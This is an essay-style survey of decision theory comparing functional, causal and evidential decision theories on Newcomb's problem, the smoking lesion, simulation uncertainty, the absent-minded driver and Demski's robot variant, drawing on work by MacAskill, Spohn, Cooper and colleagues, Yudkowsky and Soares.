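Climbing is worse than staying in every column, so Carl won't climb, and he gets nothing. Fiona considers only the cells where she and Death are in the same place, so she climbs and gets $500. Levinstein and Soares say that every standard version of CDT rules out climbing. They make one exception for Wolfgang Spohn's unusual version, which also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

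This case tests the dominance argument directly, but it has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. A convinced two-boxer can say that if Death is waiting in Damascus, climbing Olympus would only have cost her a dollar. Anyone who finds the climb obviously right has a reason to reject the argument, but the example gives others no new reason to do so. The coin seems the stronger case, because a causal theorist can see the appeal of buying it without giving up two-boxing. Neither case favours FDT over EDT, since Eve, the EDT agent, also buys the coin and climbs the mountain.

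### Predictors who don't model the agent

Fiona does better than Carl in these cases because she treats Death's location as dependent on her decision function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill questions whether that dependence marks a sensible boundary. A predictor needn't model anyone's reasoning. For example, if Scots tend to take one box and the English two, the predictor could ask only where the agent comes from. Or the predictor could paint the clear box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that the agent will struggle not to pick that box.

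On the most natural reading of FDT, Fiona treats these links as mere correlations and takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people rely on links like these, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem meant to motivate it. He adds that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her forecast.

Levinstein and Soares accept the verdict for a similar example. If 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the agent knows that the predictor looks only at her blue eyes, they say she should take both. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that Death's choice depends on the agent's function whatever method he uses, as long as he is reliable, because somebody who goes by eye colour could be just as reliable. The test must instead be whether the forecast would have been different if the function had returned something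 else, which is true of Death's appointment book but not of a chart of eye colours.

Several commenters on MacAskill's post think two-boxing is clearly right when the predictor goes by nationality. An English participant who knows that only Scots get the million can't get it by taking one box. Eve would also take both boxes, because once she takes her nationality into account, her choice is no further evidence about what the box contains. The objection is therefore strongest when the agent can't observe the trait, as with the gene in the mixed-predictor example. Fiona takes one box against a simulator and both against an equally accurate gene reader, although a participant who saw only the predictors' records couldn't tell them apart.

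Abram Demski replies to MacAskill that these may be two kinds of problem, and that an FDT agent should one-box only when the prediction depends on her function. He still shares the intuition that FDT two-boxes too often, and he treats the examples as requirements that an eventual theory of logical counterfactuals should meet.

### Dependence by degrees

Demski also suggests that even a prediction based on nationality may depend slightly on the agent's function. Suppose that 10% of Scots grew up with a particular fairy tale, and that it partly explains why they and the agent take both boxes. If she imagines reaching the opposite conclusion, she should perhaps imagine them reaching it too. Demski says that the link with the prediction would then be much weaker, perhaps too weak to change the prediction.

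Whether the link is strong enough depends on how the predictor uses the figures. Suppose she forecasts whatever most Scots do. If 70% of them take both boxes, a drop of 10 percentage points doesn't change the forecast, but if 55% do, the same drop reverses it. If she instead fills the box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who take only one, the shift is worth $100,000 to Fiona, a hundred times what Fiona gives up by leaving the clear box. So FDT might recommend one-boxing even here. But the 10% is an invented figure, and nobody has a method for working out the real one.

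MacAskill targets the same weakness by asking where dependence begins. He imagines a physical condition, S, that tends to make people one-box and also puts money in their opaque boxes. FDT recommends two-boxing because S is only a common cause of the choice and the money. In a second version, another person examines S and fills the box if she sees that S will make the participant one-box. MacAskill expects FDT to switch to one-boxing, and asks why it should matter that the influence now passes through an observer.

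A commenter who works at MIRI replies that FDT needn't switch, because S is still upstream of the decision. That seems right if the observer reads S like a label. But if S is the state of the participant's whole brain, and the observer has to follow the participant's reasoning to its conclusion, then the observer is modelling the decision function and Fiona should one-box. MacAskill imagines a process that gradually becomes more like a predictor, and its stages fall between these two cases.

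FDT's advice must change somewhere along the way, but the mixed predictor case showed that having a switching point is not a special problem for FDT. Demski adds that CDT has the same kind of switching point. Two problems can look alike to Eve but differ in their causal structure, and Carl's choice changes somewhere between them. It is harder to say what changes gradually while the advice switches suddenly. Fiona needs to know how much a process that partly resembles her reasoning depends on her function, and Levinstein and Soares concede that there is no full theory of similarity between algorithms.

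In Andy Egan's *Psychopath Button*, functional decision theory's advice depends on how psychopathy is related to the agent's decision function. Fiona, who follows the theory, can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she doesn't want to die. Levinstein and Soares suggest that being a psychopath consists in being disposed to do such things. On that view, whether Fiona is a psychopath depends on her decision function, and she never presses. They also mention a model in which psychopathy bypasses her reasoning and partly controls her acts directly. Her function's output then doesn't affect whether she is a psychopath, and she might press if she thought it unlikely enough that she was one. The story leaves open which model is correct.

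MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same function if its meaning is reversed abroad. He concludes that whether the predictor and the agent share an algorithm also depends on how somebody chooses to interpret the symbols.

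One commenter answers that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each state of one corresponds to a state of the other, and that this is all Fiona needs. If her simulation answers in French, she can pair "une boîte" with "one box" and reason as before. This handles differences of notation, but it may count too many physical processes as matching Fiona's function. MacAskill points out that on most accounts of computation a physical process runs very many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match Fiona's function under some pairing of states, she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice of boxes. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must avoid this consequence, and he regards this as one of the main obstacles to finding one.

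## Can ordinary causal decision theory reach the same verdicts?

FDT's proponents can't yet say which physical processes match an agent's decision function. A causal theorist who could reach FDT's verdicts without appealing to logical dependence would avoid that problem. There are several arguments that she can, all of which keep CDT's rule that only physical effects count. In some, the agent decides before the prediction is made. In others, she is unsure whether she is the person choosing or part of the prediction.

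### Committing before the prediction

Carl, who follows CDT, would bind himself to take one box if he could do so before the predictor studies him, just as he would when the boxes are transparent. CDT recommends this commitment because it physically affects what the predictor later puts in the opaque box. Burgess, in *The Newcomb problem* (2004), divides the problem at the point where the predictor has gathered her information. Before that point, an agent can influence what goes into the opaque box and should commit to one-boxing, but afterwards the evidence supports taking both boxes.

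Yudkowsky built a test on this idea in 2010, and he and Soares later repeated it. Carl can accept or refuse each of two binding commitments. The first takes effect before the prediction and makes him take one box. The second keeps him from smoking in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Carl accepts the first but refuses the second, because it would deprive him of a pleasure worth $1,000 without changing his chance of cancer.

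Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent can't consistently both one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares test whether an agent would want to commit to a choice in advance, and conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters to decisions. But Carl, their example of a causal decision theorist, distinguishes the problems using physical causation alone. A causal theorist can therefore accept the test and say that it shows only when commitments are worth making.

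If Carl could rewrite his own decision procedure, he could make many such commitments at once. Following CDT, he would change only how he responds to predictions based on information gathered after the change. Suppose one predictor scans him on Monday, he rewrites himself on Tuesday, another predictor scans him on Wednesday, and he then plays Newcomb's problem with each of them. He will take one box in the game based on Wednesday's scan and both boxes in the game based on Monday's, because nothing he does on Tuesday affects what Monday's predictor saw. If both predictors model Fiona's decision function, she takes one box in both games and needs no advance warning of either.

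The same limit applies to twins. If Carl commits to cooperating with his copies before he is copied, the copy inherits the commitment, so making it causes the copy to cooperate with him. But a commitment to cooperate with a twin who already exists would bind only Carl, and he would expect to lose $1,000 by making it.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor who bases the prediction only on the agent's genes and perhaps the state of the universe at her birth. No commitment she makes during her life can affect this prediction, so she would have to imagine choosing her own genes before she was born. The rule "do what CDT would have told you to commit to" is therefore not definite advice until it specifies how far back to go. An agent who follows functional decision theory doesn't need to know when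 the information dates from, because she considers whether the predictor used it to work out what her decision function would return.

### Deciding before the prediction

Carl may only be able to form an intention, with no way to bind himself to it. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, shows why forming one could be difficult. A scientist offers an agent $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks it. She can foresee that by noon she will have no reason to drink, so it seems that she can't sincerely form the intention.

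Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that a causal theorist should drink the toxin in the toxin puzzle and take one box in Newcomb's problem. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but he came to find the usual excuse, that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, "self-pitying".

His argument depends on separating the decision from the act. The usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem includes the act but not the mental state that produces it. Spohn adds a node for the agent's whole decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead to her choice, and calls the result a reflexive decision graph. Eells had drawn a graph of this kind in 1982, with an unknown common cause behind both the decision and the prediction. Spohn proposes that the decision itself is the common cause:

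```
Eells
                   +--> decision --> act --+
unknown cause -----+                       +--> winnings
                   +--> prediction --------+

Spohn
                   +--> act ---------------+
decision ----------+                       +--> winnings
                   +--> prediction --------+
```

In Eells's graph, an agent who knows her own decision situation learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so she should take both boxes. In Spohn's graph, deciding to take one box makes the predictor more likely to fill the opaque box, and every arrow represents ordinary physical causation. Spohn tells an agent to smoke if a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. He would advise against smoking only if the desire caused cancer by some separate route. Like FDT, his theory recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem.

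A traditional causal theorist could accept Spohn's graph and still take both boxes. She would intervene on the act, which cuts the arrow from the decision to the act and leaves the prediction unchanged. Spohn answers that the agent calculates with a simpler graph, from which the decision node has been removed. The decision is a common cause of the act and the prediction, so removing it leaves a correlation between them. He represents this correlation by an arrow from the act to the prediction, even though the prediction came first. The arrow stands for the common cause he removed, not for backwards causation.

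Spohn justifies the direction of this arrow by comparing early and late effects of the decision. If the arrows followed the order of time, Pearl's surgery would delete the arrow into the act from an early effect, such as the prediction, but keep the arrow from the act to a later effect. Spohn sees no reason to treat the two effects differently just because of their timing. But a two-boxer could also treat them alike by deleting both arrows. Spohn's rule therefore presupposes that the agent should evaluate her decision and not just her act. Fiona's approach is similar, except that the node she intervenes on is the output of a mathematical function, while Spohn's is a physical state that occurs at a particular time.

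Spohn's node is a physical state, so it has to occur before the prediction. But in the usual story, the agent first hears about the boxes after the predictor has left. Spohn suggests that a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating. Similarly, he says, people may have believed for years that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever thinking about it. He concedes that this suggestion may be the weak part of his account. It seems plausible for someone with settled views about such problems, but not for someone whose deliberation in front of the boxes could still go either way.

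Spohn also says that someone who has really decided refuses to reconsider. If the agent can reconsider in front of the boxes, her new decision comes too late to influence the prediction, and under CDT she should again take both. His graph also gives twins no reason to cooperate, because neither twin's decision physically causes the other's.

Poellinger's reply to Spohn, *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* (2013), reaches one-boxing by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model instead of using reflexive graphs. This approach avoids the problem of when the agent decided, but it no longer relies on physical causation alone.

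### Wondering whether one is the simulation

Suppose that the predictor makes her forecast by running an exact simulation of the agent, who has the same thoughts and seems to see the same boxes. The agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice physically causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. Scott Aaronson and others have argued since 2005 that this uncertainty could lead a causal theorist to one-box. Cooper and colleagues calculate how much better one-boxing is for an agent who gives each possibility a probability of 1/2:

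0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

The causal theorist should take one box as long as she thinks there is more than 1 chance in 1,001 that she is the simulation. If she thinks the chance is one half, she expects one-boxing to gain $499,500. Against a perfect predictor, Fiona expects it to gain twice as much, $999,000, because she thinks her output determines both the prediction and the act. The causal theorist thinks she controls only one of them and doesn't know which.

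As in the bomb case, the argument works only if the agent would care about the real person even if she were the simulation. She wouldn't need to care much. At even odds, it is enough if she would then value the real person's money more than a thousandth as much as her own. Cooper and colleagues build in this concern by assigning utility to the outcome of the whole problem, whether the agent turns out to be the real person or a simulation.

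Selfishness is a greater obstacle in the twin dilemma. Even if neither twin can tell which one she is, a selfish twin gains $1,000 by defecting in either case. She would have a reason to cooperate only if she wanted the money to go to one particular twin, whether or not she is that twin. Fiona, however, cooperates even if she is completely selfish.

Philosophers also disagree about how confident the agent should be that she is the simulation. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the opaque box at random. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The prediction is therefore right 75% of the time. Halfers keep the probability of heads at 1/2, because the agent faces the boxes either way, which leaves a probability of 1/4 that she is the simulation. Thirders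 point out that there is one agent after heads and two after tails, so they give 1/3 to each of the three positions she could be in.

With the usual prizes, both take one box. But suppose that the large prize is only $2,500. In advance, one-boxing is worth 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875 and two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625. Once they face the boxes, the two calculate the advantage of one-boxing as follows:

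- Thirder: 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 = about $167
- Halfer: 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125

The halfer takes both boxes, although a policy of one-boxing was better in advance. The thirder takes one.

Uncertainty about being the simulation can even lead an agent who updates on her evidence to choose as an updateless agent would. In the coin bet described earlier, the predictor pays the agent $2 on heads only if she would have paid $1 on tails. Suppose that, after heads, the predictor checks this by simulating the agent seeing tails. A thirder who sees tails considers it equally likely that she is a simulation after heads or the real person after tails. Paying earns $2 if she is the simulation and costs $1 if she is real, so she expects to gain $0.50, the same as the policy of paying was worth before the toss. She therefore pays, even though she has conditioned on everything she sees.

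This argument works only if the predictor simulates the agent. If the predictor instead reads a gene, or proves a theorem about the agent's source code, the agent cannot be a simulation. The agent must also be unable to tell the simulation from reality. If it knows that the simulated boxes are blue and it sees red ones, it knows that it is real and takes both. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about twins who wear shoes of different colours.

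They also suggest that an agent might think she could be the prediction even when the predictor runs no simulation, because whether she identifies with something should depend only on how it functions, and an accurate prediction matches her choice. This would extend the argument to predictors who use a page of notes. But the agent must then judge which things function as she does, which is the same judgement FDT requires. She must also believe that she might be a page of notes, which Fiona needn't believe.

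### When CDT endorses the best policy

The thirder's choice illustrates a general result that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 about problems of imperfect recall, in which an agent may make the same choice several times without being able to tell the occasions apart. An agent and her simulation are in this position. Jessica Taylor gave a version of the result in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). UDT is updateless decision theory, and SIA, the self-indication assumption, is another name for thirding.

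A thirder's credence that she is in a given position now is the expected number of times she will be there divided by the expected total number of choices she will make. To test a policy, she assumes that she follows it, calculates these credences, and checks whether a different act would do better on this one occasion. CDT endorses the policy if no act would. According to the theorem, CDT combined with thirding endorses every policy that has the highest expected utility in advance.

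To see why, suppose the agent changes her policy to take a certain act slightly more often. The change in her expected utility in advance is very nearly proportional to the sum of what the act would gain her in each position, weighted by how often she expects to be there. A thirder's credences are proportional to the same weights. So if the act looks better to her now, changing the policy slightly towards it would have raised her expected utility in advance, and the original policy wasn't the best.

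The converse is false, because CDT also endorses some policies that aren't the best. In a version of Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver problem, a driver comes to two exits that look the same, and at the second she doesn't remember passing the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If she drives on with probability p at each exit, her expected utility before the trip is (1 − p) + 2p².

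| Probability of driving on | Expected utility in advance | Does CDT endorse the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1/4 | 0.875 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | Yes |

Always driving on is clearly the best policy, but CDT can also endorse always leaving. A driver who expects always to leave will infer that she is at the first exit, since she would never reach the second. If she drove on just this once, she would leave at the next exit and get 0 instead of 1, so she leaves now. CDT also endorses driving on a quarter of the time, which is the worst policy of all. A driver who follows it is 80% confident that she is at the first exit, where driving on loses her 0.5, and 20% confident that she is at the second, where it gains her 2. The expected loss and gain are both 0.4, so she has no reason to change.

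Fiona asks what would happen if her function returned "drive on" at both exits, and compares 2 with 1. The CDT driver considers changing what she does at one exit while holding the other fixed, and neither change improves the result by itself. She could add a rule that, among the policies CDT endorses, she chooses the one that is best when judged in advance. That would give her the right answer, but she would be choosing by comparing whole policies, and CDT would only endorse the choice.

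Cooper and colleagues extend the theorem to imperfect copies of the agent. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who chooses twice because a drug wipes her memory in between. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. She resembles Dorothea imperfectly, as though she ran three simulations of Dorothea for each choice and followed the majority with probability 5/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea thinks she is simulated with probability 6/7. CDT then endorses cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy as judged in advance. It also endorses always defecting, as well as cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy.

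The extension works even without literal simulations whenever the behaviour of the other parts of the world varies smoothly with the agent's policy and those parts' choices are otherwise independent. It can fail if their behaviour can jump suddenly. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, no reasonable rule for assigning these credences leads CDT to endorse the best policy. A reasonable rule, in their sense, gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist and none to being in a position that can't occur.

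Using the theorem to recover FDT faces a more basic difficulty. Cooper and colleagues define the best policy evidentially, by conditioning on the agent's policy, and they don't specify what kind of connection makes other things vary with it. In the earlier example, the predictor reads a gene that 95% of one-boxers and 5% of two-boxers have. If the agent counts the gene among the things that vary with her policy, then under the simplest version of their method she assigns a probability of 1/2 to being, in effect, the gene. One-boxing then comes out $449,500 better. Updateless EDT also recommends one-boxing, but Fiona takes both boxes. To match Fiona, the agent would have to count only things that depend on her decision function, and the theorem doesn't specify which those are.

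### Where logical dependence is still needed

A causal theorist can match many of FDT's verdicts about predictors if she commits early enough or if the predictor simulates her. She can also take one box even when both boxes are transparent if she evaluates whole policies, as in the updateless version of CDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe.

A causal decision theorist has a harder time matching FDT's verdicts about agents who merely reason alike, such as the two players whose species independently developed the same decision theory. Suppose both players are selfish and each can see which species she belongs to. Neither can make a commitment that affects the other, and neither is running a simulation, so under CDT both should still defect.

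Many causal theorists will be content with that verdict, since neither player can change what the other does. Anyone who thinks the players should cooperate needs a decision theory based on more than physical causation.

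## Does the smoking lesion separate functional from evidential decision theory?

A prisoner's dilemma between two players who merely reason alike separates FDT from CDT but not from EDT, because Eve (EDT) and Fiona (FDT) both cooperate. When Eve and Fiona observe nothing before choosing, they choose differently only if the problem contains a correlation that Eve takes into account and Fiona ignores. The standard example is the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms (1980).

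An agent is deciding whether to smoke. In her world, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also causes lung cancer, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Of people with the lesion, 99% develop a cancer that always kills them, compared with 1% of people without it. The agent can't find out whether she has the lesion, and nothing she does can affect it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

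Carl, the CDT agent, smokes because smoking gains him $1,000 and doesn't change his chance of cancer. Eve, the EDT agent, refrains because smokers usually have the lesion and she would rather learn that she doesn't smoke. Fiona, the FDT agent, smokes, although she agrees with Eve about taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's problem with new names

Behind Gibbard and Harper's claim that no rational agent can consistently both take one box and smoke is an observation that Yudkowsky and Soares explain. A model of Newcomb's problem becomes a model of the smoking lesion if one simply renames its parts:

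| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| The agent is disposed to take both boxes | The agent has the lesion |
| The predictor forecasts two boxes | Cancer develops |
| The opaque box is empty | The agent dies |
| The agent takes both boxes | The agent smokes |
| The agent takes one box | The agent refrains |
| The forecast matches the disposition 99% of the time | Cancer matches the lesion 99% of the time |

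The probabilities and payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so Eve values refraining at $990,000, the same as taking one box, and smoking at $11,000, the same as taking both.

In this model, smoking is a perfect sign of the lesion, because an agent's act in the original always matches her disposition. Eve would refrain even if smokers were only about 0.1 percentage points more likely than non-smokers to have the lesion, because it raises the chance of death by 98 percentage points.

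Carl's causal graph also stays the same after the renaming. In both problems, something he can't affect determines whether he gets the $1,000,000, and he then chooses whether to take a further $1,000. He takes it both times. Causal theorists have used this parallel to argue against one-boxing. They say that refraining from smoking is clearly a mistake because it can't remove the lesion, and that taking one box is the same mistake because it can't put money in the box.

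### Two desires and two functions

This argument doesn't apply to Fiona because she can't reuse her graph from Newcomb's problem. In that graph, an arrow runs from her function's output to the prediction. Whether she gets cancer doesn't depend on her function's output, so the graph for the lesion problem has no such arrow.

Drawing the new graph takes some care. The lesion affects what the agent wants, and her desires are among the inputs to her decision. But a lesion can't change what a mathematical function returns for a given input, only which function her brain computes. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give Fiona two possible utility functions. With the lesion, she values smoking at $1,000. Without it, she values smoking at −$1. Each utility function produces its own decision function, and the lesion selects which of the two controls her act:

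```
output if she likes smoking -----+
                                 |
output if she dislikes it -------+---->  A: her act  ---+
                                 |                      |
lesion --------------------------+                      +---->  V: value to her
   |                                                    |
   +-------------------------------->  cancer  ---------+
```

Fiona doesn't know which utility function she has. She calculates with it, but she can't inspect it.

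Suppose that she does have the lesion, and let p be the probability she gives to having it. The output she sets is the one for people who like smoking. That output controls her act only if she has the lesion, in which case her 1% chance of survival is worth $10,000. If she doesn't have it, survival is worth $990,000 to her and the other function controls her act. Let q be the probability that the other function returns "smoke". The two options then have these values:

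- Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
- Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The terms for a lesion-free Fiona are the same in both lines, so q makes no difference, and smoking is worth p × $1,000 more than refraining. If p is one half and q is 0, smoking is worth $500,500 and refraining $500,000. A Fiona without the lesion does a similar calculation, finds that smoking would only cost her money, and refrains, so the correct value of q is indeed 0.

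The correlation that puts Eve off smoking runs from the act back to the lesion and on to cancer, without passing through the effects of smoking or the output of either decision function. One can call this a *bypassing correlation*. Someone who knew what both functions return would still learn something about Fiona's health by watching her light a cigarette, because that would reveal which function controlled her action. In Newcomb's problem, someone who knew what Fiona's function returns would learn nothing more about the opaque box by watching her choose.

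When an agent has no observations to condition on, FDT and EDT differ in which correlations they count. Eve, who follows EDT, and Fiona, who follows FDT, both count correlations that run through the output of their decision function, but Eve also counts correlations that bypass it. The smoking lesion is a clean example of this difference only if Eve's act tells her something about the lesion that she didn't already know.

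### The tickle defence

Eve might notice that she craves a cigarette. The craving is strong evidence that she has the lesion, and she has this evidence before she decides whether to smoke. Refraining won't weaken it.

Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed this thought into a defence of EDT in the early 1980s. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) describes a "tickle" as a reliable signal of some underlying state. If Eve felt a tickle in her little finger exactly when the opaque box was full, she would already know whether it was full, and her choice of boxes would give her no further evidence. The tickle would *screen off* the act from the contents of the box. Eells argued that a sophisticated agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires always provides such a signal, which he called a metatickle.

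Applied to smoking, the defence goes as follows:

1. The lesion leads a rational agent to smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires in the light of which smoking is the best option.
2. Eve knows what she believes and desires.
3. Once she takes this into account, whether she smokes is no further evidence about the lesion.
4. Her probability of cancer is therefore the same whether she conditions on smoking or on refraining.
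5. Smoking is worth $1,000 more to her, so she smokes.

If only people with the lesion love smoking, Eve's craving makes her certain that she has it. She then values smoking at $11,000 and refraining at $10,000. If some healthy people love smoking too, the craving might leave her 80% confident that she has the lesion. Her chance of survival is then 20.6% whether or not she smokes, so she values smoking at $207,000 and refraining at $206,000. In both cases, Eve conditions on her act and decides to smoke, as Carl and Fiona do.

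The argument depends mainly on its first two steps. The second fails if Eve can't tell what she wants, as Yudkowsky and Soares assume of Fiona. The first fails if the lesion can make her smoke without changing her beliefs or desires. If it always made her smoke regardless of what she had concluded, she would have no decision to make. But if it did so only occasionally, she could learn something about the lesion from seeing herself smoke that she hadn't learned from her cravings. Huttegger reaches a similar conclusion by modelling how an agent's beliefs change as she deliberates. He finds that EDT and CDT still conflict in some cases, but only where the agent doesn't expect to be fully effective in carrying out her choice.

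Benya Fallenstein, who worked on decision theory with Soares, was uncomfortable with the smoking lesion as the case against EDT because it assumes that the agent is unsure of its own desires. People often are, but this is an odd assumption about a system whose designers wrote its goals down. An AI system would know its own utility function, and if it updated on that knowledge, it would make the right choice while following EDT.

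### Whether the defence makes Eve take both boxes

If self-knowledge leads Eve to smoke in the smoking lesion, it may also lead her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and miss out on the million. Eells and Jeffrey welcomed this, because they wanted EDT to agree with CDT. According to Huttegger, they reasoned that the predictor can forecast Eve's choice only because of something in the way she thinks. If she is rational, this must influence her choice through her beliefs and desires. By the end of her deliberation she knows what those are, so her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction, and she should take both boxes.

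Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the tickle defence yields a version of EDT that smokes and takes both boxes. But they criticise the defence for lowering Eve's probability of taking one box to zero, which leaves her unable to evaluate that option.

The two problems require different amounts of self-knowledge, though. To smoke, Eve only needs to know that she likes smoking. Knowing that she likes money is no help in Newcomb's problem, because everybody who faces the boxes likes money, and some of them take one box and some take both. What the predictor has worked out is where Eve's reasoning will end, and while she is still reasoning, she doesn't know that herself. The version of EDT that results depends on how much she knows when she evaluates her options:

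| What Eve knows about herself | Smoking lesion | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Not even her desires | Refrains | One box |
| Her desires, but not how her reasoning will end | Smokes | One box |
| Her final beliefs and desires | Smokes | Both boxes |

In the middle row, Eve does exactly what Fiona does. An evidential theorist can therefore recommend both smoking and one-boxing without mentioning decision functions. Gibbard and Harper thought that combination was impossible, and FDT's proponents present it as their theory's achievement.

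Eve has to justify stopping at the middle row. According to Huttegger, James Joyce holds that a choice is fully rational only if the agent makes it with all the information available to her. On this view, an agent who ignores what she could learn by finishing her deliberation is deciding too early. Eve can answer that the missing information is her decision, which she can't learn in advance and then use to reach that same decision. Her answer seems right for an agent who has to work out what she will decide, but less so for one who can foresee it and is only confirming it.

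### A correlation that disappears

Yudkowsky and Soares also object to the problem in a way that favours EDT. If everyone in Eve's world follows EDT and believes the story, nobody smokes, and the correlation disappears, as it did with the predictor's gene. The statistic that persuaded Eve to refrain is then false of people like her, so she refrains only because her model of the world is wrong.

Carl and Fiona don't have this difficulty. In a population of Fionas, those with the lesion smoke and those without it refrain, so smokers die more often. Fiona's beliefs about the correlation are accurate, and she smokes anyway. For Eve's beliefs to be accurate too, the people around her would have to make their choices in a different way than she does, and she would have to be unaware of both this difference and her own desires.

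Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the smoking lesion problem is "badly confused". They say they discuss it only for its historical importance, and they advise philosophers to abandon it. This is hard to reconcile with their paper's opening summary, which lists the smoking lesion as a case where FDT agents gain more utility than EDT agents. Their later analysis leaves no fair comparison between the two, because an EDT agent who knows her desires also smokes, and one who doesn't know them has been given false statistics.

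### Demski's robots

Abram Demski agreed that the problem was ill-posed and tried to repair it in a 2017 forum post, *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. In his version, the population consists entirely of EDT agents, and their own behaviour sustains the correlation.

A factory has built equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1 because cigarettes cost money. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. All robots value their own destruction at −100. Each robot knows all of this except which kind it is.

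The robots' design keeps them from knowing which kind they are. Each robot has one module for beliefs and another for decisions. The decision module uses the robot's utility function to evaluate options, but the belief module has no access to that function or to the decision module's workings. A robot can learn what it wants only from what it does, so it can't feel a tickle beforehand. Each robot also very rarely tries an act at random, so no act has probability zero.

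If robots smoked only on those random occasions, smoking would not be evidence of anything, and the smoke-lovers would want to start. If every smoke-lover smoked and no other robot did, smoking would prove that a robot was on the hunter's list, and the smoke-lovers would want to stop. They settle at a rate between these extremes, where the expected loss that smoking indicates equals the pleasure of smoking. A commenter calculated that, with equal numbers of each kind, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the random trials alone would make them. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, compared with 50% for one that refrains. Multiplying that difference of 10 percentage points by the 100 that the robot would lose gives an expected loss of 10, which equals the pleasure of smoking.

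Smoke-lovers therefore almost never smoke, even though smoking would gain each of them 10 and wouldn't put any of them on the list. More of them smoke if nearly all robots are smoke-lovers, because a robot that refrains is then probably doomed anyway. By the same commenter's formula, if 95% of robots are smoke-lovers, about 53% of the smoke-lovers smoke.

A CDT smoke-lover smokes, and so does Fiona, since the list doesn't depend on her function's output. By Yudkowsky and Soares's method, she would value smoking 0.5 × 10 = 5 more than refraining, because she thinks there is a 50% chance that the smoke-lover's function controls her act. EDT agents do worse here without any false statistics, so Demski's repair answers the complaint about the population.

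It also poses a problem for updateless EDT, which MacDermott and colleagues think could probably replace FDT. Ignoring observations doesn't help the robots, because a robot has its utility function before it observes anything, and whatever policy it picks is evidence of what that function is. Demski concludes that the robots seem to need CDT, by which he means any theory that uses counterfactuals, including a suitable theory of logical counterfactuals.

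One commenter suggested that updateless robots could avoid the problem by all adopting a program that follows CDT and consults their true utility function when it makes the decision. Another participant replied that robots who dislike smoking wouldn't agree to this, because they don't know that they dislike it and would fear building a successor that smokes. They would rather write the dislike into the program by hand, but doing so would reveal what kind of robot they are, and the problem would return.

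### The mirror image

Another commenter accepted Demski's calculation but argued that the same ignorance can hurt CDT. In this version, robots don't mind being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 if the hunter then destroys it, but −90 if it survives, because it falls ill. Other robots lose 100 by smoking, whether or not they are destroyed. Not smoking is worth 0 to every robot.

The hunter will destroy every smoke-lover whether or not it smokes, so each of them would gain 10 by smoking. A CDT smoke-lover doesn't know that it is one, so it calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and refrains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover and can expect about 10. It therefore smokes, which is the correct choice.

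Demski called this an excellent example and looked for a rule that would handle both cases. He proposed that the agent measure the *gain* from an act. She first updates on having chosen the act, then compares it with the alternative while keeping her revised beliefs about herself. In the original case, this rule makes smoke-lovers smoke, provided they already tend to. The commenter showed that it fails in the mirror case, and Demski conceded the point. With equal numbers of both kinds of robot, one that refrains has at most a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover, so the gain from refraining is at least 40, compared with 10 for smoking.

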